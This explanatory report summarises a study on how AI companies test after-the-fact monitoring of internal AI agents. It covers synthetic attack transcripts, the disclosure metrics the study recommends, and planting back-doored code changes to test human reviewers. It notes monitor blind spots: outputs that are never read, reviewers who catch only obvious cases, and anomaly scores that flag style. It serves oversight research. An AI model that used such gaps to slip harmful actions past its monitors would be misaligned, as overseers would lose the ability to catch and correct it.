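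GovAI's 2026 study *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* found a gap in how companies report on offline monitoring, which means checking transcripts after the agent has acted. Companies test this monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this result means little if employees notice only obvious cases.

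GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. It also asks for the share of outputs that monitors read, since monitors can't flag outputs they don't read. Anthropic has extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

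Pistillo and colleagues found no published tests of human reviewers comparable to those of automated monitors. They propose planting known flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. US airport security does something similar by adding images of fake weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. Reviewers who suspect a test may look more carefully than usual, so the results probably overstate how well they normally perform.

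GovAI adds that synthetic attacks must resemble real ones for the results to be informative. This is especially important for anomaly scores, because a transcript invented by a researcher or a model may have an unusual style, and a perplexity or density score could flag it only for that style. Testing the monitor on harmless transcripts produced in the same way would reveal this, because it would flag them too.
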